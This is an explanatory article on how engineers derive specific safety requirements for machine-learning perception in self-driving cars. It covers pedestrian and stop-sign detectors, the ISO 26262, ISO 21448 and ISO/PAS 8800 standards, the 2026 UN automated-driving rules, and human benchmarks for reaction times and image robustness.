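# Deriving Specific Safety Requirements from General Ones in Autonomous-Vehicle AI

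## What it means to derive a specific requirement from a general one

A self-driving car relies on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while the system is on. Laws and safety standards set broad demands, or general requirements, for such a car. For example, it must be free of unreasonable risk, or drive as safely as a careful human, which is the standard in the 2026 UN rules. An engineer training one of the car's neural networks cannot build to a general requirement directly, because it contains nothing about images, error rates or training data. The engineer needs derived requirements, which are more specific. Each is obtained from a broader requirement and is meant to help satisfy it.

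Engineers can seldom deduce a specific requirement from the general one alone. Getting from "no unreasonable risk" to "find the pedestrian in at least four camera images out of five" also takes a design for the car, assumptions about speed and weather, and a judgement about how much error the rest of the car can tolerate. If one of those is wrong, the car can meet every requirement derived from it and still hit someone. Safety engineers therefore want traceability, a documented link from each derived requirement to the one it comes from and to the evidence that the car meets it.

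### Down the levels at a pedestrian crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) works through one such derivation. Its example is an imaginary car approaching a crossing on a British town road. A camera behind the windscreen takes 30 images, or frames, per second, and a neural network draws a box around each pedestrian it finds. The network is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data. The car is designed to drive itself only in daylight and on UK roads, in variable weather. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD).

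| Level | What it constrains | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| General requirement | The whole vehicle | No unreasonable risk |
| Vehicle safety goal | Vehicle behaviour in one kind of situation | The car stops if a pedestrian is crossing |
| Allocated requirement | One component's share of the goal | At 50 metres, the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position |
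| Model requirement | Quantities a model developer can measure | The detector misses a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five and places each within 50 cm |
| Data requirement | Training and test data | Images show UK crossings, at all the distances that matter, with every pedestrian labelled |

The safety goal comes from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for vehicle behaviours that could cause harm and for their causes. One such behaviour is driving on while someone is crossing. Another is stopping when nobody is crossing, which Gauerhof and colleagues set aside to keep the example small. That choice matters for the requirements derived from the goal, because a detector that reports pedestrians everywhere would satisfy the goal in the table.

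The 50 metres in the allocated requirement is the paper's estimate of the car's stopping distance. The paper assumes a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that sheds about 20 km/h each second on a damp road, but at that rate the car stops in three seconds and covers only 25 metres. The estimate would be right if the car braked half as hard, or if it included a second and a half of reaction time that the paper leaves out. The error is on the cautious side for the pedestrian, but it makes detection harder, because a person twice as far away appears half as tall in the camera image and detectors do much worse on small figures.

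The component that receives the detector's output ignores changes that last a single frame, so an occasional miss does no harm. Gauerhof and colleagues therefore allow a pedestrian to be missed in one frame out of five. This is stricter than requiring an average recall (the share of real objects that are detected) of 80% over a test set, because a detector could reach that average while missing one pedestrian in five in every frame. The 50 cm tolerance is based on an assessment that this distance leaves enough margin.

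Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set different model requirements for the same crossing. The model must detect any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locate the specified feature within 5 pixels. They offer both numbers as examples and give no calculation for them. Because a pixel covers more road far from the car than close to it, a fixed tolerance in pixels lets the error in metres grow with distance. Hawkins and colleagues also warn against relying on any single score. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 does less harm than reading it as 70, but both mistakes lower accuracy equally.

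Gauerhof and colleagues group their fourteen data requirements under four properties the data must have, which are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Most of the fourteen derive from higher-level requirements. The detector must cope with defined failures, such as a scratched camera lens, so the data must include images that show the effects of those failures. The detector must rarely miss a pedestrian, so the human labellers must not miss any either, because an unlabelled pedestrian trains the network to ignore people who look similar. The levels are not strictly separate. The rule that a box may be at most 10% larger than the pedestrian applies to the labels in the 2020 paper and to the model's output in the 2021 guidance.

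### Back up: verification and validation

Engineers usually draw the process as a V. Requirements run down the left side, each more detailed than the last, and tests run up the right side, each matched to the requirement at the same level. Verification checks that a component meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that meeting those requirements makes the vehicle safe.

At the bottom of the V, Gauerhof and colleagues checked a public collection of driving videos called JAAD against their data requirements. The camera's resolution and position passed, but much else failed. The videos come from North America and Eastern Europe and show no pelican crossings, a common British type with push-button signals. They contain no fog, no running pedestrians, and nobody with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket. Most of the people in them are far closer to the car than 50 metres. An accuracy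 score computed on the same videos would not have revealed these gaps.

One level up, they trained a network on JAAD and measured its log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over settings with different trade-offs between misses and false alarms. The rate was 29.03% for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. For unobstructed pedestrians it was 46.78% at heights between 50 and 75 pixels and 7.96% between 100 and 200 pixels, so the hidden factor of two in the braking distance could decide whether a detector looks hopeless or merely poor. These results are weak, but they do not strictly establish whether the network meets the requirement, because a miss rate over separate images cannot show whether the network loses any one pedestrian in more than one frame in five. The team lacked the software to follow individual pedestrians from frame to frame.

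Hawkins and colleagues add rules for verification. The development team must not see the verification data, because they would otherwise tune the model to those particular images. Every model requirement needs at least one verification activity. Engineers then install the model in the car's hardware and test the integrated system in its operating scenarios, where other parts of the system can compensate for the model's errors. For example, a tracker can keep estimating a pedestrian's position through a few frames of missed detections, because the pedestrian is unlikely to have disappeared in that time.

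Validation catches mistakes in the requirement itself. The crossing example counts a person as "close" within one metre of the crossing and assumes that anyone farther away will not step out before the car arrives. At 60 km/h the car covers 50 metres in three seconds, and a jogger covers about nine. A jogger five metres from the crossing therefore falls outside the detector's requirement but can still be in front of the car when it arrives, and the detector could pass every verification test. Hawkins and colleagues describe two ways to find such gaps before training a model. Experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate a system that obeys them exactly and observe what happens.

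### Faults and insufficiencies: ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) organise this work for road vehicles, dividing hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a dead camera or a bug in the braking software. In its concept phase, engineers define the system under study, analyse its hazards and their risks, and write a functional safety concept (ISO, 2018). Each hazard receives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The rating depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could control it.

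*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains that the safety goal takes its rating from the hazard and passes it to every requirement derived from that goal. The rating determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test. For software, the standard lists 83 methods, from coding guidelines to types of integration test. It assumes that enough rigour reduces the risk from software failures to an acceptable level, without developers having to measure an error rate. That assumption does not suit a detector, which misses some pedestrians however carefully engineers develop it. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, still excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well the electronics work when nothing is broken.

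ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that remain in a car with no faults. It attributes them to functional insufficiencies, which are limits in what the system can do or gaps in its specification. For example, a network trained without images of umbrellas might overlook a person under one. Rain is then the triggering condition, because it brings out umbrellas. Developers must search for such insufficiencies and triggers, change or restrict the function where the risk is too high, test it in known hazardous scenarios, estimate the risk from unknown ones, and keep monitoring it after release. The standard does not cover cybersecurity. ISO has marked it for revision, and a later document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.

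Both standards aim at the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO (2022) defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", without giving a numerical limit. Under ISO 21448, the developer has to supply an acceptance criterion, for instance one accident per so many kilometres, taken from traffic statistics. The developer also sets a validation target, a value used to argue that the car meets the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a certain length.

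### Why nobody can simply test the top requirement

How long would the endurance run have to be? Suppose the developer wants fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, one in a hundred million hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of driving T hours without one is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the run must be so long that a car failing at rate λ would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

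e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For λ = 10⁻⁸ that gives about 3 × 10⁸ hours. One car driving day and night would take some 34,000 years, and a thousand cars would take 34. A single failure raises the required total to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours.

The calculation also makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the car stays unchanged throughout. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that developers will have to keep improving these cars after sale, and each new version of the software weakens the evidence from the old one. The second assumption is that the test hours resemble later driving. Marko and colleagues point out that no description of an ODD can list everything that may happen in it, and that there are too many combinations of conditions to test them all, so some scenarios always remain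 untested.

Deriving requirements for individual components can greatly reduce the testing needed to support a general requirement, but it adds assumptions that need their own support. Suppose two detectors with different sensors each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both fail together once in 100 million encounters. About 30,000 encounters without a miss are enough to support each detector's figure, whereas testing the pair's figure directly would take about 300 million. This reduction depends entirely on independence, which fails if, for example, fog blinds both sensors. Proving independence to that precision by testing alone would again take 300 million encounters, so the case for it has to rest on an argument about how the sensors fail.

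### Why a learned component resists specification

The left side of the V assumes that engineers can completely specify what each component must do, which nobody can do for a pedestrian detector. In the classic statement of the problem, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) compared two requirements. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" has a precise definition that a programmer can implement with radar or laser sensors and ordinary signal processing. But "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" can't be defined precisely, because no one can list the conditions that make something a pedestrian.

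Partial definitions of "pedestrian" exist. An upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected, is very probably a pedestrian. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a person in a wheelchair fails it. A necessary condition is being less than eight feet tall, but most other things on a pavement meet it too. Making these conditions more formal does not help much, because "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian" is.

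Other fragments concern changes to the image. If F is the detector and g is an alteration to the image I that should make no difference, such as shifting everything one pixel to the right or adding snow, then F(g(I)) must equal F(I). This requirement doesn't define a pedestrian, but it covers every possible image, which no finite training set does. Developers can use it to generate test images.

Salay and Czarnecki proposed rewriting the software requirement of ISO 26262 as the strongest partial specification that engineers can manage, plus a set of requirements on the data to cover the rest. The data should span the range of possible inputs and represent the riskier ones more heavily. They also proposed that engineers first check whether they can specify a safety requirement completely and, if they can, program it instead of using machine learning.

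By one count, about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 are unusable without a specification, even if engineers can read the program. If a neural network that no one can read has a specification, engineers can still use nearly all the testing methods but only about a quarter of the verification methods. A partial specification therefore makes some of the methods usable again.

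People label the training examples, and those labels determine whatever the specification leaves out. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. The experiment did not involve pedestrians, but labellers could similarly change their minds about how to label a person half hidden behind a van or stepping off a bicycle.

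### Where the breakdown stalls in practice

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who do this work. They held seven interviews, most of them in groups, with 19 participants from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. Each lasted an hour and a half to two hours. The participants included product owners, system architects, test and machine-learning engineers, data scientists and a safety engineer. The researchers recruited through open calls to the Swedish automotive industry, their own contacts and those contacts' contacts, then coded the transcripts by theme. New themes had become rare after the fifth interview. The study is good evidence of what the difficulties are, but its sample is small and comes from one network of firms, so it is poor evidence of how common they are. Confidentiality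 also kept actual target values out of the study.

Participants discussed the breakdown of requirements in every interview. One described starting from a limit of one collision in a billion hours (which would take three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate) and dividing it over the parts of a functional architecture, then over smaller and smaller pieces. Several said that traditional methods work until they reach the learned component. Some had given up on the V-model for the driving software as a whole. They began with rough requirements and refined them after simulation and road tests, so their requirements came from the tests as well as from the overall goal.

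Requirements were hardest to derive at the lowest level, for data and annotation (the labelling of images). One engineer could work out roughly what accuracy a function needed but could not say how precise the labels had to be, because that depended on how the developers' software worked. The requirement had to be translated several times, and "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". Another engineer, who worked on image quality, found that although sharpness is easy to measure, its effect on a model's performance was "not at all linear". A third asked whether a recall of 100% would be good enough if precision, the share of detections that are real, were only 50%. That can't be answered from the detector alone, because it depends on what the car does when it brakes for something that is not there.

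Two years later, research had still not closed these gaps. Shahbeigi and Hawkins surveyed published methods for writing safety requirements for learned components. They found no concrete, practical way to achieve traceability and no agreed definition of robustness, although the guidance requires every model to have robustness requirements. They also found that AMLAS, of which Hawkins is the lead author, gives no detailed help with writing model requirements, judging them or showing where they came from.

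Shahbeigi and Hawkins found that some of the methods they reviewed record links, for example in a matrix that pairs elements of a goal model with elements of a safety analysis, but not the reason for each pairing. They suggest attaching a satisfaction argument to each link, a written explanation of why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the upper one. For the limit of one missed frame in five, the argument would have to cover consecutive misses. A detector that loses a pedestrian for one full second in every five would still meet that limit on average, and in that second a car at 60 km/h travels almost 17 metres.

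## Matching a human driver: the 2026 UN rules and a test of image recognition

The 2026 UN rules require an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The phrase is useful in a law because most people have a rough idea of what such a driver does, but it doesn't specify a reaction time or crash rate, so manufacturers and regulators have to supply those. Researchers in Canada have made a similar comparison for single images. By their standard, if frost on a photograph does not stop people from recognising a car, it should not stop a neural network either.

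### Two treaties, one set of rules

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. Its members voted twice on identical texts because two treaties cover vehicle standards, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under a 1958 treaty, members accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer whose car passes in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. A 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, China and Canada, has no such arrangement.

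GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises the forum's working papers, lists the 1958 version as UN Regulation No. 185 and the 1998 version as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation 185 is not in force yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that it would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to the treaty's members on 30 July gives them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object, the regulation takes effect at the end of that period, which should be the end of January 2027. The secretary of the responsible working party also gave that month when the forum voted.

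Countries that belong only to the 1998 treaty have to write the rules into their own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China's delegate described a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on the draft, including how it might relate to future domestic action. NHTSA is also rewriting its voluntary guidance on automated driving and plans to take comments on that guidance until July 2027.

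### From one sentence to a safety case

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the rules have two top-level requirements: the system must pose no unreasonable safety risk, and it must drive no worse than a careful, competent person would. Meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other. A car could crash less often than careful drivers do and still pose an unreasonable risk if, for example, it regularly failed to detect people in wheelchairs.

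The forum's draft guidance divides the driving task into nominal, critical and failure situations. Nominal situations are ordinary traffic, where the car must obey the rules of the road. In critical situations a collision threatens, for instance because another car cuts in. In failure situations something in the system has broken. A June amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), requires manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, whether with fallback operation, duplicate or different systems, or the removal of some automated functions.

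Possible responses include bringing the car to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop on the shoulder, and returning control to a person. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have asked for changes to this part of the rules. They pointed out that a manufacturer could read the text as requiring the system to start handing over whenever the user asks, even if the user is in no state to drive. They also want one category of system to stop the car by itself when too little time remains for a person to take over. Giving control to someone unprepared plainly breaks the general requirement, but the wording derived from it did not clearly rule this out.

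Definitions cause similar trouble. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but that some experts asked whether the proposal would require a car to respond to insects. The working party left the question for further discussion.

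The manufacturer brings its evidence together in a safety case, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes as a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The safety case must show that the system can perform the entire driving task safely. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must document what each simulation tool covers and its limits. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system and a recorder for safety-relevant data, and must monitor and report on its vehicles after release.

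Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely on these elements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers therefore derive much of the specific requirements themselves, and the approval authority judges the result.

That makes the links between requirements and evidence especially important, and some of these links are missing from the regulation. In a September 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK compared the requirements in Regulation 185 with its provisions for assessing them. It found that some requirements have no matching assessment provision and that some provisions don't correspond to any requirement. The UK asks whether to align the assessment section with the rest, simplify it or remove it. Authorities can still examine a requirement that has no matching provision, but they may examine it differently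 from one another.

The UK has also considered letting suppliers obtain approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeating the same assessment for every type of car. However, the UK paper lists two difficulties. Someone would first have to divide the requirements between supplier and carmaker, and one company might withhold information from the other. Stopping in time, for example, depends on both the supplier's detector and the carmaker's brakes, so neither company alone can show that the car will stop in time.

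### Who decides what a careful driver would do

In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance on how to apply the careful-driver requirement. The revised July wording, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful driver as a general, technology-neutral concept for comparison. Manufacturers should explain how they determine what this driver would do and how they allow for differences between countries. They may use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach or a combination, and the guidance does not favour any of these.

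To use a reference driver, the manufacturer models a human driver or collects data on real ones, then compares the automated car with that reference in the same situations. The choice of drivers matters because crash statistics, such as those Waymo uses to compare its fleet with human driving, include drunk and distracted drivers, who are not careful. The guidance therefore says that manufacturers should select, process and interpret such data appropriately.

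In a behaviour-based approach, the manufacturer writes down what careful drivers do and checks whether the car does it. In a method from the Dutch research organisation TNO (2025), researchers identify what people in a particular place expect of drivers, express each expectation as a mathematical statement, and find the range of values that corresponds to competent human driving. They also rank the expectations by importance. An expectation such as "leave enough room behind the car in front" would become a minimum time gap, which engineers can measure in every test drive.

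Some evidence suggests that simple measurements of this kind track danger. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research that used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, which means that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on this measure than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. But cars must get close before they collide, so part of this result is unavoidable, and a manufacturer cannot learn from it what distance a careful driver would keep.

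The main argument for leaving the choice open is that a driverless city taxi and a motorway lorry face different hazards, and no existing driver model covers both. A model written into law would also be hard to correct if it turned out to be wrong. The argument against is that the manufacturer chooses the standard for judging its own car. Under the 1958 treaty, other members then have to accept an approval based on a lenient choice.

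Some years earlier, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales heard related objections when they considered three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Critics objected that all three were too low and that standards must be measurable. Statisticians can at least calculate an average, although competent and careful driving sounds more demanding than average driving.

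The guidance is unlikely to settle this soon. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum can adopt it in March 2027 at the earliest. That is about two months after Regulation 185 should take effect. The guidance will add no new obligations, and an authority that suspects a manufacturer of choosing an easy comparison will find little in it to support a refusal.

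### A careful driver with a fixed reaction time

An older regulation, UN Regulation 157, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. An annex contains two mathematical models of a competent and careful human driver. Authorities can use them to judge whether such a driver could have prevented a crash when another car cuts in, when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one, or when the car ahead brakes. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes both models and tests them on cut-ins.

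The simpler model works from fixed thresholds. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 90 km/h when a car in the next lane, travelling at 54 km/h, moves across in front of it. The gap between them shrinks by 10 metres per second. The model handles the cut-in as follows:

1. The other car moves more than 37.5 cm from the centre of its lane. Up to that point, the model treats its movement as normal wandering.
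2. The model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. In those 1.15 seconds the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres.
3. The model brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding, which here means a gap of less than 20 metres.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² and stays there. The gap shrinks by about another 9.5 metres before the two speeds match.

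The model therefore needs a gap of 21 metres when the other car leaves its wandering zone. If the gap is 25 metres, the model avoids the crash with four metres to spare, so the automated car should avoid it too. If the gap is 18 metres, the model crashes, so the benchmark does not require the automated car to avoid the crash.

Olleja and his co-authors tested whether real drivers do better. They took 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on American roads. In each, they removed the driver's braking from the reconstruction, let the car continue at constant speed, and put the model in control once it called for braking. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

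The simpler model braked in 34 events. It braked later than the human driver in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second across all 34, and it crashed in three where the human drivers did not. Half a second is enough to change the verdict in the 18-metre example, because a driver who braked that much sooner, and just as hard, would have two metres left.

All three crashes involved a car moving sideways quickly. The model waits 1.15 seconds however fast the other car moves, whereas people's reaction time depends on urgency. If a car 1.8 metres wide drifts out of a lane 3.5 metres wide at half a metre per second, the model brakes just after the car touches the line. At 1.5 metres per second, the car is already more than a metre over the line when the model brakes.

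The second model predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the threat. It avoided every crash, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them. Once it braked for a car still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues point out that such early braking can make the benchmark unfairly strict. For example, if a car drifts slightly and then swerves across two seconds later, the model has already slowed down and avoids a crash that a careful person, who had no reason to brake for the drift, could not have avoided.

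The sample favours the human drivers in one way, since it includes only events in which they avoided a crash, but this probably matters little because only three of the 685 events originally selected were crashes. The researchers also left out distracted drivers, which suits a comparison with careful ones. On the other hand, two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and drivers who saw the danger early and slowed gently might never have entered the data. If the drivers were no better than average, as the researchers suspect, a model of a careful driver should have reacted sooner than they did. The evidence against the simpler model is fairly strong for cut-ins but does not extend to the other two situations.

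The values in the simpler model are also hard to trace. Regulation 157 gives no sources or reasons for them, although Japan's carmakers' association has published some of the background. An earlier study tested both models, but only on everyday motorway driving, where a late reaction seldom has consequences.

The European Union took a different approach in Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles. The regulation combines performance requirements and tests with documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system is free of unreasonable safety risk over its lifetime.

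That demand applies far beyond cut-ins, but it does not specify what the car should do in one. The driver model gives an answer for each cut-in that a simulator can check within seconds, but it does not cover most of driving, so a car could match the model in every cut-in and still carry an unreasonable risk elsewhere. Regulation 185 does not set the numbers, and the manufacturer has to defend them in the safety case.

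### How much frost can people see through?

None of these rules specifies how well a neural network must see. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, derived requirements for this from experiments with people. Two of them, Salay and Czarnecki, had earlier proposed that harmless changes to an image, such as added snow, should leave a detector's output unchanged, but that proposal did not define how much snow still counts as harmless.

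The researchers started from a checklist of 1,470 hazards in computer vision and kept the 954 that a change to a single image can represent. They compared these with the image changes in two software collections and chose eight changes: shifts in the red, green and blue values, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and random noise.

Software settings are a poor measure of such changes, because brightening a dark photograph helps the viewer and brightening a pale one does the opposite. Hu and colleagues instead used visual change, written Δv, which compares the altered image with the original. They calculated it from an existing score called visual information fidelity (VIF), which is 1 when the altered image looks as good as the original and falls towards 0 as it gets worse:

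Δv = 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image; otherwise Δv = 1 − VIF

About 2,000 people, recruited online, then saw each image for a fifth of a second and labelled it "car" or "not a car". For each of the eight changes, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five answers per image. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers sorted the answers by Δv and looked for the point where people did significantly worse than on the originals.

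This gave them the limits for two classes of requirement:

- **Correctness-preservation:** the network's accuracy on altered images, up to the limit, must be at least as high as on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation:** the network must give the same answer before and after the change, up to the limit, at least as often as it does when the change is barely visible. Nobody has to label the images for this test, because it compares the network's answers with each other.

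For photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, the limits were:

| Change | Limit for correctness (Δv) | Limit for prediction (Δv) |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue shift | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |

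People tolerated a lot of blur but much less colour jitter. For contrast, their answers began to change at 0.28 but their accuracy held until 0.77, so between those values the new mistakes and new correct answers must have roughly balanced.

The limits apply only to the kind of image tested. On CIFAR-10, a collection of low-resolution pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61 for both requirements. A carmaker would therefore need a new experiment with images from its own camera. The limits also depend on the size of the experiment. With more answers, the researchers could have detected a smaller drop in human performance, and the limits would have been lower.

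### Thirteen networks and no passes

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers on six of the eight changes. None met any requirement with 95% confidence. The classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 lost between 0.8 and 8 percentage points of accuracy, while those trained on ImageNet lost between about 0.1 and 0.5 points.

Four of the ImageNet classifiers met the prediction-preservation target on average for at least one image change, but not with enough certainty to pass. Three of them did so for frost. The best of these, ANT_SIN, kept 99.27% of its answers, against a required 99.0%. The two requirements also revealed different weaknesses. The classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy images ranked fifth of six in the consistency of its answers.

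The 95% rule explains some of the failures. ResNet50, a widely used network, lost 0.45 points of accuracy on noisy images, with a standard deviation of 0.61. With that much uncertainty, a network would have to score a full point higher on noisy images than on clean ones to pass. ResNet50 was right on 99.5% of the clean images, so it could gain at most half a point. A larger test would reduce the uncertainty.

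Small losses can still matter. Under frost, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.57% to 99.07%, which means that its errors more than doubled.

A network can also satisfy correctness-preservation while performing badly, because the requirement compares its accuracy on altered images, such as those with frost, with its own accuracy on clear ones. In the paper's example, ResNet50 recognises one of three original pictures and a third of the altered ones, which satisfies the requirement. The network is therefore allowed to miss most of the cars that people recognised. To meet the standard in the paper's title, a developer would need to set a separate minimum for accuracy on clear images.

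These networks are also old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers had not trained any of the tested networks on the full range of changes that people tolerate, and they suggested that doing so might be enough to meet the requirements. They wrote the definitions to fit object detection as well, with average precision in place of accuracy, but left those experiments for later.

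### From recognising a car to driving carefully

A network that met both requirements and also did well on clear images would recognise cars in frost about as reliably as people who glance at a photograph. A driver's task is harder in some ways, since the car may be small, partly hidden and one of many things to watch. But a driver can keep looking, while the participants had only a fifth of a second. Limits based on a glance may therefore leave out conditions in which a driver would still see the car.

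Averages over separate images also hide runs of misses, as they did for the pedestrian detector. Frost stays on a camera from one frame to the next, so a network that misses a car in one frame may miss it in the next twenty. Software that bridges an occasional missed frame cannot help much with such a run. The average also depends on how often each degree of frost appears in the test. Hu and colleagues sampled the settings evenly, but in real weather some are more common than others.

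The cut-in example suggests how a developer could derive an image-recognition requirement from a driving requirement. With a gap of 25 metres, the simpler driver model has four metres to spare, and the gap shrinks by 10 metres per second. An automated car that otherwise reacts and brakes like the model can therefore detect the other car up to 0.4 seconds late, or 12 frames at 30 frames per second, without hitting it. The derived requirement would limit how many frames in a row the detector may miss in frost, and the developer could trace that limit back to the performance of a careful driver. The limit would hold only for that speed and gap, so the developer would have to repeat the calculation for the worst combination the car is meant to handle.

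Even with a perfect detector, the car could still crash if there is frost on the road as well. Suppose ice halves the available braking. The car then needs 16 metres to match the other car's speed but has only 13.5 when it starts to brake, so it crashes. If it had been driving 3 km/h slower, it would have matched the other car's speed in time.

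## A stop-sign detector built to ISO/PAS 8800

The Canadian researchers based their limits on frost and blur on experiments with people, not on an analysis of what could go wrong on the road. They also did not say what a carmaker should do when a network fails to meet a limit, as all 13 of their networks did. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers both matters. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI, chiefly machine learning, in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too quickly, for ISO to give detailed requirements. Developers instead build a safety argument for their own system, and they still use the two older standards for hazard analysis.

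Under ISO/PAS 8800, every AI safety requirement must trace to an assumption, to a critical scenario, or to a safety requirement that the vehicle's designers allocated to the AI system. Otherwise it must address a possible cause of a functional insufficiency, such as fog that hides a sign. The developer must also justify why meeting the requirement is enough. If the AI system does not meet a requirement, or meets it for only some inputs, the developer must report this to the people responsible for the vehicle as a whole.

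Hawkins (2025), who also led the AMLAS guidance, works through one pass of this process for BSI, the British standards body, in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. His example is a neural network that finds road signs in camera images, and he concentrates on stop signs.

### From missed signs per 1,000 miles to 95% of frames

The derivation starts with an analysis, in line with ISO 26262, of how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins gives neither figure, but if the car may miss one sign out of 200, for example, the acceptable probability is 0.5%.

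The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the system's designers then decide how many detections the decision software needs and how far from the sign it needs them. Three requirements for the learned component follow:

- It must detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
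- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

False detections matter because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. If the detector gets a sign's position wrong, the car may apply the sign to the wrong road. For example, a car staying on a motorway might brake for a sign meant for traffic on the exit.

The 80 metres should allow a comfortable stop from the car's top speed on a bad road, but Hawkins doesn't state that speed. With a one-second delay and braking at 3 m/s², the car can stop within 80 metres from about 43 mph. From 60 mph, the limit on many British country roads, it would have to brake at nearly 7 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

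The 95% requirement does not follow from the acceptable number of missed signs, because misses can cluster, as with the pedestrian detector. If all signs are in view for the same length of time, a detector could meet the requirement and still miss ten of the 200 signs entirely, ten times as many as allowed.

As worded, the requirement on false detections allows them in 99% of frames. Hawkins presumably means that the detector must report no sign in at least 99% of frames that don't contain one. Even that allows 18 false detections a minute at 30 frames per second, so the decision software has to filter most of them out.

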